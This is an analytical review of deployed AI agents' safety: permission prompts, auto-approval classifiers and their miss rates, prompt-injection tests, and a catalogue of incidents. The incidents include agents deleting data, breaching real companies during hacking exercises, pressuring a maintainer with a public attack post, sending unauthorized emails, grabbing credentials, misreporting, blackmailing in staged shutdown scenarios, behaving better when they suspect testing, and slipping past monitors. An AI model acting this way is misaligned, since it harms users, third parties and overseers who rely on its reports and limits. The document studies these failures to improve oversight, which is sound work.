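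Estimates of how often summaries lose instructions differ widely. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' main tests, summaries kept only 17% of constraints on average, but the researchers inserted most of these into long, unrelated texts and mostly used smaller models. Salle and colleagues found that 81% of instructions survived in 44 real coding sessions, which is a better guide to deployed coding agents. The summaries in those sessions dropped 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch, compared with 6.2% of those about what to build. An agent can recover a half-built feature from the project's files, but a request to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation.

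The email case is a realized harm (grade 1), though this rests on the owner's account and the mail may have been recoverable. It does not confirm the claim about lifelong learning, because the agent did the damage after losing information rather than acquiring it.

This is also the easiest of the memory problems to fix. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions and is left intact by compaction. Copying the rule back into the input after each summary brought violations down to zero. After the event, OpenClaw told Yue that it had done something similar by saving her approval rule to its memory. But in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user's first message after compaction repeated the constraint. Denying the agent permission to delete emails would have been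 safer than either kind of reminder.

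## Approval prompts and permissions

Most agent products began by having the user decide what the agent may do. An approval prompt shows the user one proposed action, such as running a command, and waits for a yes or no.

Anwar and colleagues doubted human oversight because of people's biases and limited abilities. The bias they named was sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. They also found "very limited work" on the risks of affordances, and no good account of how those risks grow as an agent gains abilities. Neither discussion mentions users who approve actions without reading them. They expected agents to run with little supervision, so they called for automated monitors.

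Researchers who study how people work with machines already knew about unread approvals. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that people assigned to check automated recommendations come to accept them without real scrutiny. The better the system performs, the less prepared these people are to take over.

### Permission designs in use

The simplest design requires the user's approval for every action that could change something. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of deployed agents, reports that Claude Code started with permission only to read files in the folder where it was launched. It needed approval to run a command, edit a file or read anything outside that folder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the default permission prompts in Manus and ChatGPT's Actions as giving no context, which leaves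 users "essentially guessing".

Users can reduce the number of prompts with allow rules, which list actions the agent may take without asking. Allowing a code formatter is harmless, but allowing every command that begins with "python" permits almost anything, because the agent can write any program and run it with Python.

A sandbox is a boundary that the computer's operating system enforces. Codex has one by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent starts with no network access, can typically touch only the current project, and asks when it needs to go further. Nobody has to judge its actions inside the boundary. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but users must turn it on. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but hard to maintain, because each new ability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

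Devin, another coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code and Codex let users switch off all the checks. In Claude Code, this is called bypass mode, and the command that starts it includes the words "dangerously skip permissions".

In the newest design, a second model decides whether to approve the agent's actions. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex.

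### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August and concludes that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate is weak evidence for that conclusion, because most requests are routine and should be approved. OpenAI's automated reviewer checks every request it receives and still approves about 99% of them, a higher share than people do. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. This shows that users are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan as a matter of taste, and they have little reason to reject a command that lists files.

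Many users avoid approval prompts. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. About 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. About half of command-line users had written their own rules allowing such commands, and many of these rules were as broad as the Python example. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same Python rule among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff. One configuration file gave Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with all checks off.

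Independent evidence supports this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts, though the sample was tiny. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt had appeared but didn't explain what the action would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks ordinary because any danger is inside the script.

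So inadequate review by users has contributed to realized harm (grade 1), although the evidence consists of users' own reports. This only partly matches the survey's claims. Anwar and colleagues named a bias in which people respond to flattery, whereas people with what researchers call approval fatigue approve out of habit. The cases of unreadable commands are closer to the survey's point that people cannot oversee what they cannot judge, though many of these users could have judged the action if the prompt had described its effect.

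### Auto mode, step by step

Suppose a user tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, and some are on the user's computer while others are on a server that colleagues share. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, the agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. In auto mode, a request like this goes through the following steps:

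1. Whenever Claude reads a file, a web page or the output of a tool, a separate probe scans the text for planted instructions. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before Claude sees the text.
2. Claude proposes an action. If the action cannot change anything, such as searching the project's files, it goes ahead. The user's narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones such as the Python rule.
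3. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control, such as Git, normally lets the user review and reverse them.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model whose job is to allow or block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict and is tuned to block when in doubt. If that verdict is to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons at length before it decides.
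5. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When no user is present, it shuts down.

The command to delete the shared branches would reach the fourth step. The classifier should block it, because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

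The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the material Claude has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the other material so that text planted in it could not reach the classifier. As a result, if Claude tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never gave that name, the classifier's input doesn't show whether Claude looked it up or made it up.

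Adding the second verdict reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick verdict alone would have blocked 8.5%, and both verdicts together would have blocked 0.4%. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user authorized. The quick verdict alone missed 6.6% of these, and both together missed 17%.

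With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as permission for it. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

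### 1,053 planted commands

Few people review that carefully, and Anthropic ran a study to measure how well ordinary reviewers do. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing harmful could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

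They blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the overlaps that Anthropic published, one can work out the full result:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Adding a reviewer like them to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

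Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous commands appeared at random times.

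The study's design probably understates how well people detect such commands at work. The testers worked with unfamiliar code in an environment built for the study, and they could reasonably assume that nothing in it mattered. A developer who sees the name of the company's live database in a command has more reason to stop. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and these commands were meant to be obvious. Together, these effects seem very unlikely to have reduced a real detection rate of, say, 80% to 13.6%.

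The classifier's 89% is the less reliable of the two figures. The planted command replaced what Claude was actually doing, so it would often have been unrelated to the user's request, which is the mismatch auto mode checks for. Real overreach is usually related to the task, so it can look like something the user agreed to.

Anthropic also sells the product it was testing and benefits when customers let it run longer. Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but asked for independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

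Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If the safety systems also flagged sessions in which the classifier had already stopped the dangerous action, counting those sessions would lower auto mode's percentage regardless of how often it fails.

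Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. By November 12, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Most new users therefore don't see a prompt for each action unless they ask for one.

### An independent test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of auto mode available in April. The researchers wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible extent of damage or the level of risk was not. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the correct one.

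Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because its classifier does not check edits to files inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. When the agent could not find the command-line tool it expected, it often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the state of the system. Of the 160 actions the classifier checked, it let through 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

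Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. That is fair, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. After one round of such changes, its miss rate on synthetic attacks by the testing company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Still, the ambiguous cases matter most for underspecification. If a request doesn't make clear what the agent may delete, a second model that reads the same request also has to guess, though it can guess more cautiously.

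File edits pose a separate risk that a more accurate classifier would not remove. Version control would not remove it either if another program has already acted on the edit.

### How OpenAI's design differs

Codex relies first on its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody under manual approval. Auto-review judged them instead and refused seven. Codex then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

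OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that automatic review changes only who answers an approval request and leaves the sandbox's limits the same. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier is the main barrier for shell commands unless the user also turns on a sandbox. OpenAI's arrangement seems sounder, because a wrong verdict can affect only the small share of actions that try to cross the sandbox boundary, and actions that run inside it without a prompt have no network to send data over. But users have to choose Auto-review, since OpenAI's documentation lists the user as the default reviewer.

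Both designs leave some actions unreviewed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could act harmfully inside the sandbox without Auto-review checking it. Their testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real cases, because synthetic cases may be easier or harder than real ones.

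The only direct comparison concerns planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without a reviewer, the test reveals little about how much protection auto mode adds. Auto-review had far more attacks to stop, and it stopped more than two thirds of those that would otherwise have succeeded.

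### Do experienced users stop checking?

Before auto mode existed, users could let Claude Code approve everything automatically. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did it in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

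People who stop approving each action may be supervising the agent less, or they may be supervising it differently, by letting it run and stepping in when it goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits the second explanation, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. Anthropic adds that, because manual approval was then the default, some of the change may just be people adjusting a setting they had never liked.

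These figures offer only limited reassurance, because even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. The Decoder summed up the same figures by saying that these users don't intervene much more often. An interruption also comes after the agent has begun to act, which is too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Neither figure shows whether anyone stopped a harmful action.

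On balance, the figures show that oversight changed form, but not whether it became less effective. If the planted-command study is even roughly right, approving every step never gave much protection, so people who stopped doing it lost less protection than it seems.

### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

In December 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro took an AWS service offline in mainland China. It had inherited broader access than the engineer using it should have had.

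Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. But The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the person operating them, with the same permissions, and that the engineer did not need a second person's approval. The second account seems more likely, because Amazon says it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after the outage, which suggests that no such check had applied to access through Kiro.

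Amazon blames the access settings and says that any developer tool or manual change could have led to the same result. It says the incident briefly interrupted one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon also says that a second outage reported by the Financial Times never happened.

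Kiro's access explains why it was able to take the service down, but not why it took an action that had that effect. An engineer with the same access might have made the same change, or might have recognized that it would take the service down. AWS told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it takes any action. So the engineer either approved this action or had set Kiro not to ask, but Amazon did not say which in its account.

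An approval prompt was a poor substitute for review by a second person. A two-person rule works because the second person did not propose the change and can refuse it. If the agent's actions count as the engineer's own, the engineer's approval is still only one person's decision.

The outage is a realized harm (grade 1), though a modest one. Like the PocketOS deletion, it fits Deng and colleagues' warning about excess permissions. It also broadly supports Anwar and colleagues' point about affordances, because access the engineer might never have used became dangerous once an agent could use it.

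### Permissions for agents

A year later, AWS announced two products that address parts of this problem. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), one gives each agent its own identity, so a company need not lend it an employee's. The other, Greenlight, lets a company write rules for its agents and uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents cannot break them. AWS offers this as an alternative to having a person review every critical decision (Wheatley, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, 2026).

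A proof removes the uncertainty of a classifier but, like CaMeL's guarantee, is only as good as the rules behind it. If AWS had run such a check on Kiro's access in December 2025, using rules with the same mistake as the engineer's role, the proof would have confirmed that Kiro was acting within those rules.

Another approach is to ask people less often and about things they can judge. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for a team running part of Kiro's own service. It reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and that the team can put controls on the rest. In one case the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes. The engineer on duty read it and made one decision about what to do next, instead of dozens about single commands.

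Prompts could also be better. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that lets users set limits, such as sending email only to addresses at their own company. Users granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with ordinary prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) organizes rules around consequences that people without a technical background can understand, such as spending money or deleting something.

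No permission system captures everything a user means by a request. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did more than anyone had asked. When a user refused an agent's request, the agent often looked for another way to get the same result. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, for instance because it would have exposed private data. But the user may have objected to the result, in which case the agent was working around the refusal, and no permission setting showed which the user meant.

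## Overreach and deception in pursuit of a task

An agent that works around a refusal may only be trying to finish its task. The alignment surveys listed the risk that the same drive could also lead an agent to deceive people, gather power and keep itself running.

### How a goal could lead to deception

Suppose an investment firm asks an agent to raise the returns on an account. More money and wider access would help, so the agent has a reason to acquire them. It cannot raise returns if someone shuts it down, so it has a reason to prevent that. And if the most profitable trade is one the firm would forbid, the agent does better by making the trade and hiding it. The same argument works for almost any goal.

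The argument shows only that an incentive exists. Whether an agent acts on it depends on how strongly it pursues the goal compared with the norms it learned in training. The incentive is also weaker for short tasks. An agent fixing a bug may gain something by using a password it should leave alone, but it has little use for power it would keep after the bug is fixed. If the argument is right, rule-breaking that helps with the current task should appear well before long-term schemes.

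When the surveys appeared, the evidence of overreach and deception came from artificial settings. In 2023 Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and picks the next action. Agents trained to maximize their score behaved somewhat less ethically than agents that chose at random. But the games often reward ruthless choices, so the agents may only have learned which choices score well.

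In the second experiment, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The company was doing badly, and a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 usually traded on the tip, although it had been warned against insider trading, and then usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade without being told to lie. This is closer to the risks listed in the surveys, though the researchers designed both the pressure and the tip.

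### Four behaviors to check separately

Each of these behaviors needs evidence of its own:

- Overreach: an agent knowingly goes beyond the scope or limits its user set. Showing this takes a limit and some evidence that the agent knew about it.
- Deception: an agent deliberately gives someone a false impression of what it is doing or has done. A mistaken report does not count.
- Power-seeking: an agent acquires access, money or influence beyond what its task needs.
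- Self-preservation: an agent acts to stop people from shutting it down, replacing it or retraining it.

If an agent uses a forbidden password once and reports doing so, it has overreached, but it has not deceived anyone or sought power in this sense.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogs 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misaligned behavior. METR began the catalog for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

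Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of what those models could do. METR found more than 100 solutions it considered cheating and picked the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously.

METR scored each incident for overreach and for deception, using four-tier scales based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The top tier is for agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier, based on how hard the same action would have been for a person (for overreach) or how hard the behavior would have been to discover (for deception). Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7, so it rated some of its own behavior.

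Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every incident.

The catalog can include only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would omit an agent that had successfully erased the evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher, acting in place of a model inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

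The companies also influenced what the public learned. Any of them could have left the assessment without an announcement, and they could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or withheld. Anthropic's large share of the public cases probably reflects how much it publishes, so the catalog doesn't show which company's agents behave worst.

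It also does not show how often agents misbehave. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in under 0.0002%. METR found that agents "routinely" overreached or deceived on hard tasks. Both findings can be true, because most responses come from easier tasks, where an agent has little to gain by cheating.

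METR's own tests and the anonymous reports supplied only 20 incidents, so at least five of the 25 that combined both behaviors came from public documents. METR believes that most of the incidents in those documents happened in real use, which is enough to put deception at grade 2, seen in deployment. The case for grade 1 is weak. For example, Replit's agent falsely told its user that a rollback would not work, but this could have been a mistake rather than deception.

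### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal and did not name the organizations.

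The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that required it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic on October 7.

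Anthropic attributes most of the behaviors to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This explanation fits the cases where data was behind a token or fee, but it does not fit the police tip well. The published accounts describe nothing that blocked the model from doing its task, and an instruction to carry out tasks on random pages could easily lead it to fill in forms. The tip was false, but there is no sign that the model was trying to mislead a murder investigation. The case looks more like a gap in the instructions than overreach or deception.

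Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Cutting access earlier would have prevented the false tip, whatever its cause.

Anthropic had seen clearer overreach earlier in its internal work. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's findings that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorized emails to complete tasks, and that it aggressively acquired authentication tokens during a pilot.

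### The maintainer who rejected an agent's code

In February 2026 an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The OpenClaw agent, using the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers who decide which changes the project accepts, rejected it under a policy that a human must be responsible for contributions. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice and gatekeeping. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh called this an attempt to shame a maintainer into accepting the code.

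The episode resembles what the surveys described, since a person blocked the agent's goal and the agent put pressure on that person. But the agent's owner later came forward anonymously, denied ordering the post, and released the file that defined the agent's personality, which included instructions to stand its ground and push back. An agent following those instructions could write such a post without any hidden aim.

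It is also unclear whether the agent exceeded a limit, because its owner had let it publish a blog with little supervision. The attack on a named person is a modest realized harm (grade 1), but it is unclear which of the listed risks it confirms.

### Security exercises that reached real companies

More serious cases came from cybersecurity exercises in which a model must retrieve hidden data from a target machine. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which such exercises had reached real systems, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic says the prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

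In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fortune (2026) reports that the package was live for about an hour and that 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third model broke into a company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. None of the victims had noticed before Anthropic told them.

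Anthropic first described these as operational failures, because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which the model read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

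In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, testers had deliberately allowed Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

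Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of the model's earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, the models said that attacking would harm real people.

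So ignorance doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Its deletion of records is therefore better evidence of the danger of unstated limits than of overreach.

Overreach gets grade 1, realized harm, because Mythos 5 intruded into the security company's database and, in the Replit deletion, an agent violated an explicit freeze. No one can be sure what the model "knew" in either case, but both are hard to explain by a missing instruction. The Mythos 5 intrusion happened during a test, but this does not lower its grade because it affected a real company.

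### Suspicion of being tested

Newer models do better in tests of this kind. In Anthropic's re-creation of a misconfigured exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that, in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Claude Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

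Testing a model in a weakened sandbox shows what it does when it has an opening, but not how often models break through an intact one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent internal evaluations found no model breaking out of the company's standard sandbox to reach outside resources, though models had made use of configuration errors.

The improvement is hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. The UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in one of its tests, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

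A model tends to behave better when it suspects that someone is checking its conduct, but it may behave worse when it thinks its environment is simulated, since attacking a simulated company harms nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues found that awareness of being checked generally led models not to attack, and they think it may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models. In Anthropic's re-creation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

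A little arithmetic shows how much the first kind could hide. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a check, *r*₁ its rate of misbehavior in those runs, and *r*₂ its rate in the rest. The test measures

*r* = *s* × *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *r*₂

If a model is suspicious in 96% of test runs, misbehaves in 3.1% of all runs, and never misbehaves when it is suspicious, then it misbehaves in about 78% of the runs where it suspects nothing (3.1% divided by 4%). The 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests, and there is no reason to think that Mythos 5.2's real rate is anywhere near 78%. But when a model is suspicious in almost every run, a low measured rate is weak evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

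Removing the clues that reveal a simulation is difficult. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their re-creation of the incident because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

### Power-seeking and self-preservation

Evidence for the other two behaviors still comes from staged scenarios. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where emails suggested the model would be shut down. In one run, it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and other insider misconduct in up to 96% of the tested scenarios, and similar behavior in other companies' models. The scenarios left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not predict what an ordinary office assistant would do.

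Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In its later simulations, some models still acted on their own motives, for example by protecting another model. Self-preservation is therefore at grade 3, demonstrated only.

Power-seeking is also at grade 3, but with less support. METR is not aware of any agent that took egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. In some real incidents, agents made smaller acquisitions to complete a task. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. This fits the surveys' argument well, but there is no sign that the model sought more than the task required.

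METR judged that agents inside AI companies in early 2026 could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

### Misaligned goals or overeager work

The two main interpretations of these incidents are that models are developing goals that conflict with what people want, and that they are trying too hard to complete the tasks people give them.

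Most of the evidence from real systems favors overeagerness as the explanation. In its incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. A hacking exercise also calls for persistence and finding ways around obstacles, so it is a likely place for a model to take both too far. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in other tests, Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when its prompt told it to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly. GPT-4's behavior as a stock trader fits the same pattern.

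Some of Anthropic's own evidence counts against this interpretation, in which the company has a strong interest. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Adjusting answers to the audience afterward does not help complete a hacking exercise. Studies of the model's internal activity also gave weak evidence that what it wrote did not always match its internal state.

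Overeagerness may also develop into deception and sabotage during training. In a November 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on real coding environments, where it learned to cheat. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. The model was experimental, but the result makes it risky to treat cheating on tasks as harmless.

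Better evidence would come from situations where the two interpretations predict different behavior. If breaking a rule does not help with the task, an overeager agent has no reason to break it, whereas an agent with its own goals might. An overeager agent should also stop once the task is finished and give up any access it no longer needs. If an agent pursued the same goal, such as keeping a particular model in service, across unrelated tasks, overeagerness would be a poor explanation. Such tests would have to keep the model from detecting that it is being tested, which is becoming harder.

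For now, overeager task completion is the better explanation of what agents have done to real people and companies. It is also easier to fix, since clearer limits and tighter permissions should help when an agent is only trying to finish its work, though they would not remove the danger. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

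## Several agents working together

Most agents in the incidents so far worked alone. Anwar and colleagues argued that testing agents one at a time is not enough, because agents that are safe alone can produce a bad result together.

### A small social dilemma

Suppose two researchers each have an agent that submits jobs to a shared computer overnight. Each agent can submit jobs at a modest rate or flood the queue. The table gives invented figures for how many jobs each researcher gets done.

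| | B is modest | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| A is modest | A: 6, B: 6 | A: 1, B: 8 |
| A floods | A: 8, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B is modest, A finishes 8 jobs by flooding and 6 by being modest. If B floods, A finishes 2 jobs by flooding and 1 by being modest. A therefore does better by flooding in both cases, and so does B. As a result, two agents that each do their best for their own user finish 2 jobs apiece, when they could have finished 6 apiece by both being modest. Economists call this a social dilemma. Neither agent has disobeyed its user, and a test of either one alone would find nothing wrong.

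Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar outcome. Agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

The argument depends on the agents having separate interests, as agents with different owners do. A team of agents that one person assigns to a single task should not have separate interests.

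### Whose agents meet

Teams of agents with a single owner are now common. Typically a main agent divides a task among subagents. Coding tools come with teams of agents that share a task list and message one another (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, *Worse Together*, 2026). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) has a separate chapter on agents under "singular governance".

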